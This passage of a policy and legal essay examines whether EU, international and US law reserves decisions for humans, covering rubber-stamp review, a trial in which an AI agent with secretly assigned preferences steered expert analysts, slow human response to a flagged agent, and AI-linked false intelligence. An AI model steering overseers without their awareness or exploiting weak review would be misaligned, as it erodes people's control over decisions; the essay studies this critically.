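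Most of the bans do not reserve a function for people, though, because a reservation assumes that the work should continue and that a person should do it. Lawmakers who banned social scoring did not want officials to do the scoring by hand. NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act is already changing* describes the two bans added in 2026, which concern AI-generated intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. Those bans are not meant to leave the work to people either.

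One of the original bans does come close. Article 5(1)(d) forbids using AI to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. It permits AI that supports a human assessment of whether a person was involved in a crime, provided the assessment already rests on objective facts linked to criminal activity.

The AI Act's clearest statement that humans should perform a particular function concerns judging. Under Recital 61, AI may support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". This wording has been in the Act since its adoption. If lawmakers had put it in an article, it would fully reserve final judicial decisions for humans. As a recital, it can guide a court interpreting the Act, but a litigant could not rely on it alone to overturn a judgment that software had effectively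 written.

The recital also does not prevent software from writing a judgment. The Commission's guidance on high-risk uses gives the example of a system that analyses the facts and submissions, identifies the relevant law, and drafts a judgment with both its reasoning and its decision. Another example is a system that drafts decisions in small claims. Both systems are high-risk, so Article 14 covers them, but they are legal. A judge with a long list of small claims might approve the drafts much as the agency's caseworkers approve recommendations, which could amount to de facto delegation.

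The same guidance contains a better safeguard against this than the recital, though the Commission presents it only as a matter of classification. A system that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out factual questions the draft appears to have missed can escape the high-risk category, because it improves work a human has already completed. A system that recommends whether a claim is admissible remains high-risk even if court staff review the recommendation later. The Commission thus considers who forms a view first. A rule built on that distinction, requiring judges to reach a provisional decision before seeing the machine's, would protect human judgment better than requiring them to sign off at the end.

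The remaining defence of the Act, that it turned a vague principle into a binding duty, is a good one. Nobody could say what would violate the EESC's formula, but a provider that sells a high-risk system with no way to stop it will breach Article 14 once the duty applies, and the Act provides for penalties.

Critics who say the principle was diluted are right that its scope shrank, but they tend to blame the wrong text. The experts had already narrowed Muller's broad question by April 2019, when they tied command to "any particular situation" and made it one of three options. The Act then kept most of what a manufacturer can build and an inspector can check. It dropped oversight of a system's broader effects on society, which is a real loss, but a duty on product design could hardly have covered them. A country that wants to decide collectively whether software should handle hardship claims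 needs another kind of law.

### International texts

Three international instruments use similar language but differ somewhat in what they leave to the public. The OECD's AI Principles of 2019 called for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination". The 2024 revision replaced this phrase with "human agency and oversight", which is closer to the EU's vocabulary. The principles are not binding, and they call on the organisations and individuals involved with AI systems to provide the safeguards.

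UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, adopted in 2021 and also non-binding, kept more of the collective idea. It extends human oversight beyond individuals to "inclusive public oversight" and leaves humans to decide whether to cede control to AI in limited contexts. It also advises that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. This comes closer to reserving a function for humans than anything in Article 14.

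The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it. Its general duty to ensure oversight suited to the context and the risks resembles the EU's. But Article 16 also requires each state to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could decide that no ban was necessary, but only after considering whether some uses should happen at all.

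## Does a human reviewer on every decision keep humans in charge?

Laws that require a human to review automated decisions assume that the reviewer will notice when the machine is wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, checked this assumption against research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the laws require.

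### Green's critique

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the term.

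A restriction on "solely" automated decisions is easy to escape because, read literally, it doesn't cover decisions with even nominal human involvement. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office advises that the GDPR's restriction still applies when a human only rubber-stamps the decision. But applying that advice requires telling a rubber stamp from a review, and Green found no policy with a standard for doing so.

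Discretion helps less than policymakers hope, because people defer to algorithms too much in some settings and too little in others. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. American judges, by contrast, often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial. It is hard to know whether a particular detention was a mistake, since nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released. But judges are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score, which is difficult to defend. Training reviewers to distrust the algorithm might have helped in London but done harm in the American courts.

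Green also argues that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges keep their discretion over how to use them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Its officials argued that the tool would have few if any unintended adverse effects because workers were willing to use their own discretion. If judges and social workers can't correct the algorithm, the argument for adopting it fails, but the algorithm stays in use and they take the blame for its errors.

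These documents are good evidence that officials use the human reviewer to justify the tools, but they don't prove that the officials would have given up the tools without one. Research cited by *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI help in negotiations, gives some support to Green's suspicion. It found that users accept an algorithm's help when they can modify its output, even if their changes make the results worse. A right to override can therefore make people comfortable with a system without improving it.

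Schwemer and Koivisto (2025) make a similar complaint about EU law in *A Warm Body in the Loop*. A "warm body" is someone who contributes only their presence to an automated process. Under the AI Act, overseers are supposed to monitor, interpret and stop systems, which they think presumes "almost superhuman capacities". The GDPR sometimes entitles people to have a human step in after an automated decision, but it's unclear whether that human is supposed to correct the decision or just make someone accountable for it. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires qualified staff only at the complaint stage, which implies that software may handle everything before that.

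Schwemer and Koivisto want EU lawmakers to explore common definitions of oversight, intervention and review. They think this work could go ahead before lawmakers decide whether, when and where humans should stay involved. Clear definitions would help a court recognise when a reviewer is merely rubber-stamping decisions. But lawmakers can hardly define a good review without knowing its purpose. An agency that wants fewer errors needs different reviewers from one that wants someone accountable for each refusal.

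### Fifty analysts and a coin

Much of Green's evidence concerns tools that produce a score or a match. Newer systems also produce arguments for their recommendations. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin that tested how far experts follow an AI agent when there is no single right answer. Pistillo and colleagues cite the result when they warn that formal human authorisation may not guarantee a human decision.

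KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes an experiment in which fifty professional analysts used a coding agent to evaluate a fictional cooperative's advisory service for farms. The cooperative's board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. Each analyst had to make four choices with two defensible options each, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. For each choice, a coin flip secretly set which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, under instructions not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

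The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. The agent's assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the analysts' recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

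A separate coin flip decided which final recommendation the agent would favour. This had a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. The agent apparently influenced the conclusion mainly through the earlier steps, so reserving only the final recommendation for a human would have protected very little.

An inspector who asked the analysts who had made the decision would mostly have got the wrong impression. When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

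Both options were always defensible, so the trial measured influence rather than missed errors. An analyst convinced by an honest argument has done nothing wrong. But the analyst heard that argument because of a coin flip, and most analysts would have chosen differently if the flip had gone the other way. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the analysts had formal authority, but the agent had most of the real authority.

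The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only fifty participants and, as KIberblick notes, the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 had started. The researchers also told the agent to advocate, and an ordinary agent might push less. But ordinary use could be worse in one respect, because a commercial model may have the same preference for everyone. In the study, a coin flip set the agent's preference for each analyst, so the preferences roughly cancelled out across the group. The researchers warn, as reported in IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), that many teams using one model could produce a false consensus.

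Experience didn't reliably protect the analysts, and it may even have hurt in an older mammography study described by The Transmitter. Fifty professionals read cases with and without computer-aided detection, and the six most skilled readers became significantly worse at spotting difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six readers are too few to support a general rule, but the result raises doubts about any policy that relies on choosing better reviewers.

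### Twenty-nine seconds

A more basic problem for the hypothetical benefits agency is time. Suppose a recession multiplies its caseload by ten, to 10 million applications a year, and the agency keeps the same fifty caseworkers. Each caseworker would sign 200,000 decisions a year and have 29 seconds for each.

At 4.8 minutes per decision, the caseworkers were assumed to form an independent view in one case out of twenty, or 50,000 of 1 million cases a year. If that share falls in proportion to the time available, it becomes one in two hundred when there are 10 million cases, which is still 50,000. The number of applications that the system settles therefore rises from 950,000 to 9.95 million a year.

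Suppose also that the system gets 2% of applications wrong, and that caseworkers catch every mistake in the cases they really consider. They then stop 1,000 mistakes a year at either caseload, but the number that get through rises from 19,000 at the smaller caseload to 199,000 at the larger. These assumptions are optimistic, since 29 seconds may be too short to form a view about any application.

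The agency could probably do better by dropping the signature. Its staff have 80,000 working hours a year, so they could spend an hour on each of the 80,000 most doubtful applications and leave the rest to the system. That would leave 99.2% of decisions without a human reviewer, and a law requiring one for every decision would forbid this. If the system picked the doubtful cases, the agency would also depend on it to flag its own mistakes. Caseworkers would never see the mistakes it made with high confidence, so they would need to spend some of their hours on a random sample.

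A weaker alternative is to let each decision take effect unless a caseworker vetoes it. People tend to leave such defaults alone. In a game described in PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, people choosing among baskets of prizes kept a pre-selected basket about 88% of the time, though some would presumably have picked it anyway. Even so, a low veto rate at the agency would be weak evidence that its caseworkers agreed with the system.

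Human review can also be too slow to control a machine, even when it starts promptly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the agent, but the run ended two and a half hours after the review began, and an AI agent can do a great deal in that time.

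### A false report about a ship

Reviewers judge the information that reaches them, which a machine may have shaped long before they see it. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, according to the CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). US forces prepared to intercept and board the ship.

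The report was false. *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026) reports that an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo, and that officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) quotes CNN's sources as saying that "military planes were in the air" by then. One source believed the incident "almost started a war".

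Nothing in these accounts suggests that a machine had authority over the boarding. An analyst made a report, and the military planned an operation in response. The military could have fully complied with a rule requiring a human to authorise the use of force while its reason for using force was wrong.

Keating thinks that people who want a human in the loop imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to pass on a computer's warning of an American missile launch. Petrov was right, and he knew that he was judging a computer's output. Officers who received the report about the ship may have thought they were reading a colleague's assessment, in which case scepticism about machines would not have helped them.

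This case supports the modest claim that a human decision can rest on a premise supplied by a machine, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and Keating points out that CNN's account doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that analysts made bad assessments before chatbots existed, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data come from. Officials also found the mistake in time.

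The same thing could happen at the benefits agency through an ordinary omission. If the system summarises a claimant's file and doesn't mention a disabled child, a conscientious caseworker who reads only the summary will reason correctly and still wrongly refuse the claim. She needs to read the file itself, because spending more time on the summary won't reveal what it left out.

### When review works

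Review does catch errors in some settings. Green acknowledges an evaluation which found that staff overrode many of the errors made by Allegheny County's tool. In a study of about 400,000 coding sessions, Anthropic found that experts in the subject of the work recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings than other users did. Expertise gave no reliable protection in the trial, but the tasks were different. An expert can often see that a program has failed or that a number is absurd, whereas the agent in the trial argued for one of two reasonable measures of productivity, so there was no comparable error to see.

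It may also help for people to define the question precisely before the machine starts. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) examined how an agent's prior beliefs affect its analysis of medical data. The effect depended on how much discretion the agent had, and it may shrink when the user specifies in advance which quantity to estimate and which measurements to treat with care. This supports having people write a precise definition of "serious hardship" for the agency, though a definition doesn't help much with cases that nobody foresaw.

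The trial's researchers suggest that agents present the strongest arguments for both sides, or ask for the user's view first. Asking first resembles the idea of having judges reach a provisional decision before they see the machine's, but it may not be enough. IT之家 reports that participants in the trial who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed than when it agreed. A written and signed opinion might hold up better than a passing preference, but the trial didn't test that.

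A different objection to decision-level rules is that they rely too heavily on human judgment. Schwemer and Koivisto call this "human exceptionalism" and warn that it may entrench flawed practices simply because people devised them. There is plenty of evidence that human judgment is inconsistent. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, found that 57 researchers rated the same idea 0.61 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale when they judged it again later. Similar drift in a benefits office could change whether an applicant is accepted, even if nothing in the application has changed.

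In the coin-flip trial itself, working with the agent seems to have prevented a lot of bad work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and a median time of 90 minutes without and 65 with. The comparison is weaker than it looks because only 11 people worked without AI, and they had chosen to, according to *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026) from another Chinese outlet, 新智元. So the 55% is six people, and those who chose to work without AI may have differed from the others in ways that affected their work. Still, the gap is large, and an employer who saw it would keep using the agent.

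Suppose again that the benefits agency's system gets 2% of applications wrong, an unaided caseworker gets 5% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 68 of every 1,000 applications, and the caseworker will be right on only 19 of those. If she always forms her own view and acts on it, as critics of rubber-stamping want, the error rate rises from 2% to 5%. Her review improves accuracy only if she can tell which disagreements to act on, perhaps because she has information from speaking to the applicant that the system lacks.

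People who want humans to hold authority even if decisions become somewhat less accurate can accept these numbers, but at 29 seconds per decision, the caseworker's own judgment almost never determines the outcome.

### Which authority the rules protect

A rule that puts a human reviewer on every decision directly protects only one of the four layers of authority, the review of cases, and it does more to ensure that reviewers can examine each case than that they actually do. It can also protect people's authority to decide cases if reviewers have enough time, have information that doesn't come through the system, and can disagree without being punished.

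Requiring a human reviewer on every decision doesn't cover the setting of goals and rules, where the coin-flip trial is particularly worrying. Choosing between yield per hectare and yield per dollar is much more like choosing a threshold for "serious hardship" than like approving a claim. Officials who draft the threshold with an AI agent may adopt its preference and sincerely regard the result as their own. Caseworkers can't correct this afterwards, because their job is to apply the threshold.

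A duty to review decisions also doesn't give anyone the power to take the function back. With ten times the caseload, the agency would now need 6,250 caseworkers to do the work without the system. If Green is right that a human reviewer reassures the public, the rule may even make withdrawing the system less likely, because fewer people will think it necessary.

To address these neglected layers, Green proposes that before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The agency could not start using it until the justification had passed public review and been approved. Green doesn't want to ban government algorithms in general, but an agency could not use one that violated fundamental rights or was poorly suited to the decision, even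 if a human checked every output.

Having a body approve an AI system comes close to what Muller meant by deciding "if, when and how" to use AI. It requires one long human judgment instead of millions of 29-second reviews. But if the approving body relies on the vendor's evidence, summarised by the agency's own AI, it could approve a system with as little scrutiny as a caseworker gives a refusal, although it would have months to look for the original files.

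## What does US law already reserve for government officials, and has it held?

Green's proposal that an agency should justify an algorithm in writing before using it resembles what US agencies already do when they hire contractors. Before a federal agency invites bids for a service, an official must confirm in writing that none of the work is an inherently governmental function, meaning work so closely tied to the public interest that only government employees may perform it. The federal procurement rules have included a list of such functions since 1996, so there is a long record of how reserving tasks works in practice. But the list was meant to keep this work from being handed to companies, and it is unclear how far it applies to machines.

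### Where the line came from

The line between government and commercial work was originally part of a policy on outsourcing. The 2003 version of Circular A-76, an instruction to agencies from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), required government personnel to perform inherently governmental activities. It also required agencies to open their commercial activities to competition, which could mean civil servants bidding against companies for their own jobs. Agencies needed to know what was inherently governmental partly so that they could put the rest up for bids. Both requirements appear in Schwabe's *Part 7—Acquisition Planning* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the procurement rules before and after a recent rewrite.

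Congress defined "inherently governmental" functions in the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act (FAIR Act) of 1998, which made agencies list the work their staff did that companies could do instead. These are functions "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform them. They include using discretion in applying government authority and making value judgments on the government's behalf, including judgments about money and entitlements. The definition normally excludes gathering information, giving advice or recommendations, and routine internal work such as running the mail room.

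By 2009 the president had complained that the line between work reserved for government and work open to contractors had blurred, and Congress had asked for a single definition. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) responded with *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). More than 30,350 people and organisations commented on the draft. About 30,000 sent the same form letter asking OFPP to reserve more work for government employees, and about 240 sent a different one warning it not to discourage outsourcing. OFPP kept the FAIR Act's definition.

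### Two tests and a standard for rubber stamps

If a function isn't on the letter's list of examples, an agency applies two tests, and meeting either is enough to reserve it.

Under one test, a function is governmental by nature if it exercises sovereign power, as arresting someone or sentencing a convicted person to prison does, however little discretion it involves. An official would therefore have to impose even a sentence fixed by statute. Some commenters objected that governments use sovereign authority in too many ways for the term to be much help, and OFPP accepted that the test's value "may be limited".

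Under the other test, which concerns discretion, a function is reserved if it involves committing the government to one course of action over another, unless existing policy already limits the choice. That policy must set a range of acceptable decisions and subject them to meaningful oversight, with an official's final approval where necessary. An agency could therefore let a contractor sell surplus trucks within a set price range, but couldn't let the contractor decide which trucks to sell and on what terms.

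Under the letter, an official's power to override a contractor is not always enough. The contractor must not be so heavily involved, or produce drafts so close to the finished product, as to "effectively preempt" the officials' decision. In OFPP's example, a contractor may draft the memorandum on whether a price is reasonable, but the official's approval is a "rubber stamp" if the government depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and cannot evaluate the draft independently or consider alternatives. Agencies should also ask whether time constraints prevent real control, in which case the only solution may be to have government employees do the work.

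This 2011 passage, written with consultants in mind, describes de facto delegation. It also provides a standard for telling a rubber stamp from a review, which Green could not find in the 41 policies he surveyed. The standard is rough, since "independently" could mean many things, but an auditor could at least ask an official what alternatives she considered.

Some commenters proposed a further test, which would have reserved functions where outsiders could create serious risks because the government would find them hard to control. OFPP rejected it because it thought the test would cover much the same functions as the existing tests and confuse people. The tests may overlap that much for contractors, but this is doubtful for AI systems whose developers can't guarantee that they are aligned. A system that maintains the software behind a national payments network might exercise almost no discretion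 over policy and still do enormous damage.

### Work near the line, and work an agency must be able to control

Contractors may perform functions "closely associated" with inherently governmental ones, but agencies must give special consideration to using government employees and supervise any contractors more closely. In practice, agencies divide a function's tasks between contractors and employees. In hiring, a contractor may screen résumés under the agency's guidelines, but employees must conduct the interviews and choose whom to hire. In rulemaking, a contractor may analyse options and draft the text, while officials determine its content.

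The coin-flip trial in the previous section casts doubt on this division of labour. The AI agent in that trial influenced the analysts' conclusions mainly through earlier choices about how to measure things, which is roughly the work OFPP's letter lets contractors do. Commenters who sent the mass form letter wanted to reserve these tasks as well. OFPP refused because agencies would lose access to outside expertise, such as that of federally funded research centres.

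The letter also covers "critical functions", which an agency needs to carry out and control its mission. Contractors may do this work too, provided the agency keeps enough trained employees to understand what it needs, work out alternatives and oversee the contractor. OFPP declined to list these functions because they differ between agencies and change over time.

The capacity requirement protects an agency's ability to take a function back, which human-in-the-loop rules mostly don't cover. An agency must be able to keep a critical function going if its contractor defaults, but it may use its own staff, another contractor or both. It could therefore meet this part of the requirement by having a second supplier ready. With AI, a second supplier would help if one vendor went bankrupt, but much less if the agency wanted people to make the decisions again and had nobody left who could.

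### What the 2025 rewrite changed

In April 2025, an executive order directed officials to cut the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main federal procurement rulebook, to provisions required by statute or necessary for sound procurement. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, issued replacement text that virtually all agencies have adopted, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

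The rewritten text, published in *FAR Overhaul*, still lists 20 functions reserved for government officials, including directly conducting criminal investigations, commanding military forces, determining foreign policy, awarding contracts and controlling treasury accounts. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) says the rewritten rules on service contracts give the prohibition on contracting out these functions more prominence than before.

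One entry became slightly weaker. The old version reserved determining agency policy, "such as determining the content and application of regulations", while the new one gives only "deciding the application of regulations" as its example. The change may have no legal effect, because the content of a regulation is surely still agency policy, but the prohibition is now less explicit for a manager who wants a company to write the rules.

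A deletion elsewhere could matter more for AI. The rewrite removed the section on Circular A-76, because Congress has blocked new competitions between civil servants and companies since fiscal year 2008. That section also contained the policy that agencies should "perform inherently governmental activities with Government personnel". The remaining rule is that "contracts must not be used to perform inherently governmental functions". Hiring a company to perform these functions would violate both. But an agency that built its own AI system and let it decide cases would be using neither government personnel nor a contract, so it would violate only the deleted policy. The FAIR Act's definition still refers to performance by employees, so the idea remains in the law.

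In June 2026 the FAR Council began the formal process of making the rewrite permanent. Its proposal, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), would move the list to the rules on service contracts and require agencies to assign enough qualified employees to watch for contractors starting to do reserved work. Contractors' documents would have to be labeled as contractor work or disclose the contractor's involvement. A similar rule for AI would be useful, because few of the analysts in the coin-flip trial mentioned the agent.

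### Has the line held?

The list of reserved functions has stayed in the regulation for three decades, even through a rewrite meant to remove rules, but it has been applied less consistently in practice.

In a 2009 memorandum, the president warned that contractors might already be performing reserved functions, though he didn't establish how often. In 2010 OFPP reviewed reports by inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (which audits agencies for Congress) and others. It identified a greater risk of agencies losing control of their missions when they used contractors for advisory and professional services, on which spending had grown disproportionately. It told agencies to check whether they had the right mix of employees and contractors.

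An agency can comply with the law and still have contractors prepare much of the material behind its decisions. A company may draft the statement of work, prepare the technical evaluation of the bids, draft the memorandum on price and later recommend a performance rating for the winner. Officials must approve the documents and award the contract. When companies have prepared that much of the file, government control over the decision depends heavily on how carefully the official reviews it before signing.

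The war in Iraq exposed a gap in the procurement list, which reserved the command of military forces but didn't mention fighting or armed guarding. In September 2007, guards from Blackwater, a company that protected American diplomats, killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square. Four years later, OFPP's letter added to the list all combat, as well as security work that directly supports combat or could well turn into it. The letter was originally addressed only to civilian agencies, so the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (2012) issued a correction extending it to all executive departments.

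OFPP also promised to work on bringing the FAR into line with its letter. Fourteen years later, the rewritten regulation still lacked the letter's entries on combat, combat-related security, choosing federal grant recipients, and representing the government in court. Agencies have therefore had two official lists, one with 24 entries and one with 20. A list of functions reserved for humans would probably need a faster way to add entries, because AI systems gain new abilities in months.

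The list also reflects what has worried officials and legislators over the years at least as much as how much harm a bad decision would do. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text, for example, a contractor may generally help to develop a regulation that binds millions of people, but may not draft an agency's reply to a letter from a member of Congress, because Congress wants to hear from the agency and not from its consultants.

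Only the executive branch applies the rule. The agency that wants the contract decides whether the work is reserved and settles disagreements through its own procedures, and OMB may revise the result. Under Section 6, the policy letter creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If a contractor decided a claim that only an official should have decided, the claimant couldn't sue under the letter and would have to rely on another law.

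### Does the rule cover software?

Read literally, the procurement rule covers some uses of AI but not others that would look the same to the public. Its stated purpose is to stop contractors from performing inherently governmental functions, and it applies to contracts for services. If an agency pays a company to decide claims, the company can't avoid the rule by having a model do the work. If the agency instead buys a software licence and its own staff run the program, a lawyer could argue that it has bought a tool, not a service. If the agency's engineers build the system, there may be no contract to which the rule applies.

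The best argument that the law also keeps these functions from software is the FAIR Act's definition, which refers to functions that require performance by federal employees. Software isn't an employee, whoever owns it. The obvious reply is that the employee performs the function and uses the software as she might use a calculator. That is convincing when she understands the claim and the program adds up the income, but much less so when no person has judged the claim and the program's output decides it. Under the general policy in OFPP's letter, government action should result from "informed, independent judgments made by government officials". That test would sensibly separate the two cases, but OFPP wrote it as guidance on contracting.

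Mei and Broyde (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that algorithmic systems, though technically tools, perform acts of rule when the state uses them to allocate benefits, process immigration claims or assess criminal risk. They conclude that such systems should be authorised in law through institutions that represent the people affected, and that those people should be able to refuse them. This requirement would also cover software an agency builds itself, because it wouldn't depend on a contract. But an agency could reply that its officials already have legal authority to decide claims and are exercising it with better equipment. Mei and Broyde's answer rests on constitutional principles, which raise separate questions about delegation.

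Federal guidance on AI has mostly set conditions for using it. OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, ensure suitable human oversight, and provide a way to appeal. High-impact AI includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights. A benefits system would very likely qualify, but an agency that met the conditions could still use it. In October 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, issued a policy on new AI contracts that could take effect before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Like the FAR list, this kind of policy applies only when the government buys something.

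### The benefits agency under the two tests

If the hypothetical benefits agency were American and had to treat its AI system as a contractor, the nature-of-the-function test probably wouldn't reserve its decisions for officials, since assessing a claim for money is quite different from arresting a person. The discretion test would reserve some of them. The system could check, under supervision, whether last month's income was below a published limit, because that involves no real choice. An official would have to decide whether a claimant faced "serious hardship", because that calls for a value judgment about an entitlement, which the FAIR Act's definition specifically includes.

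The engineers who picked the hardship threshold would also violate the rule, because choosing it amounts to determining agency policy. Officials could fix this by setting the threshold themselves and leaving the system to apply it with little discretion. The rule therefore gives agencies an incentive to replace judgment with published criteria. That would make decisions more predictable, but it wouldn't help an applicant whose hardship the criteria don't cover.

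The letter's warning about preemption seems to apply to the current arrangement, even though the agency could point out that the system only makes recommendations, which the Act normally treats as outside the definition. A caseworker with 4.8 minutes who forms an independent view in one case out of twenty depends on the system for the other nineteen, and OFPP specifically told agencies to consider time constraints.

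Splitting the function into tasks would help a lot. If 800,000 of the million applications depend only on income, the system could assess those while officials check samples and control the payments, because the list reserves the payment of public funds for them. The fifty caseworkers would then have 24 minutes for each of the 200,000 hardship claims, assuming somebody else did the sampling. Giving each of those claims an hour would take 125 caseworkers, compared with 625 for the whole caseload. Officials would also have to conduct any eligibility hearings, which the list reserves for them. The sorting is the weak point, because if the system wrongly treats a hardship claim as a simple question of income, no caseworker will see it unless it turns up in a sample or the applicant appeals.

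Under the policy letter's reasoning, an agency with too few people to check a contractor's work should consider having its own employees do the work, which takes even more people. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency in that position could meet the letter's standard only by hiring or by using the system for fewer tasks.

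## Do constitutions forbid handing public power to a machine?

Constitutional limits on who may exercise public power don't depend on a contract, as the American procurement rules do, so they might also cover an agency that builds its own AI system. In the United States the main candidate is the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress may hand its lawmaking power to others. Germany and France have rules that deal with automated decisions more directly.

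### The intelligible principle

Article I of the US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, which can't set every freight rate or air-quality limit itself. The test for how much power Congress may delegate dates from *J. W. Hampton* (1928), according to Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The taxpayer in *J. W. Hampton* argued that Congress had less freedom than usual to delegate when it set customs duties. The Court disagreed and held that Congress may give others discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. In later cases, the Court has looked for a general policy and for boundaries on the agency's authority. It expects more guidance when a decision affects the whole economy than when it concerns a narrow technical point.

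Only two statutes have failed this test, both in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of petroleum products without any criterion for when to do so. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for trade and industry across the country. The Court has accepted instructions as broad as regulating in the "public interest". The Harvard Law Review's comment on the 2025 case, also titled *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, calls the doctrine "remarkably lax".

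The Court was harsher when Congress gave power to private companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it struck down a statute that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. It called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the businesses they would regulate. Congress then passed a statute that let boards of coal companies only propose minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this statute in 1940.

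The 2025 case tested both rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecommunications companies to subsidise services for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter a private non-profit estimates what the subsidies will cost and adds up the revenue the telecommunications companies expect. The FCC divides the cost by the revenue to set the share of revenue each company must pay. For the first quarter of 2022 the share was 25.2%, so a company expecting revenue of $100 million would have owed $25.2 million.

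The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Congress had told the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount, which the majority read to mean enough but no more than needed. The majority accepted the non-profit's role because it gave advice and the Commission made the decision. The three dissenters thought Congress had given away its power to tax.

The *Hampton* test therefore remains unchanged. The rule against delegating power to private parties also remains in force, though Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined the majority, doubted that the Constitution contains such a separate rule.

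### Approval "regardless of how freely given"

The challengers had also argued that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the non-profit's figures. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that it is enough that the advice an agency gets can't take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". How often the agency revises the advice doesn't decide the legal question. The majority added that revisions might be rare because the non-profit discusses its figures informally with the FCC before submitting them, or because its task is so narrow that there is little to dispute.

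Kagan was right that the rate of approval proves little by itself. But the majority went further and made the quality of the approval largely irrelevant. This matters for AI because the hypothetical benefits agency could truthfully say that no recommendation takes effect without an official's signature, however hurried. That signature might count as a rubber stamp under the federal guidance on inherently governmental functions, but the Constitution seems to require less than the guidance does.

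A court could still distinguish the benefits agency's case from the FCC's. The Commission appoints the non-profit's board, approves its budget and writes the rules it applies. The non-profit may not make policy and must ask the Commission whenever the rules are unclear. If the benefits agency's system interprets "serious hardship" without referring the question to the agency, it does what the non-profit is forbidden to do.

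The timing of approval could matter as well. Under FCC rules, the quarterly figure is "deemed approved" if the Commission does nothing for 14 days after publishing it. The majority accepted this because, on its reading, the Commission had already reviewed the estimates and set the figure before the 14 days began. The ruling would therefore support an agency less strongly if a machine's decisions took effect unless an official vetoed them (humans on the loop, in Baum and Laux's terms) than if an official had to approve them first (humans in the loop).

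### Is the machine a thermometer?

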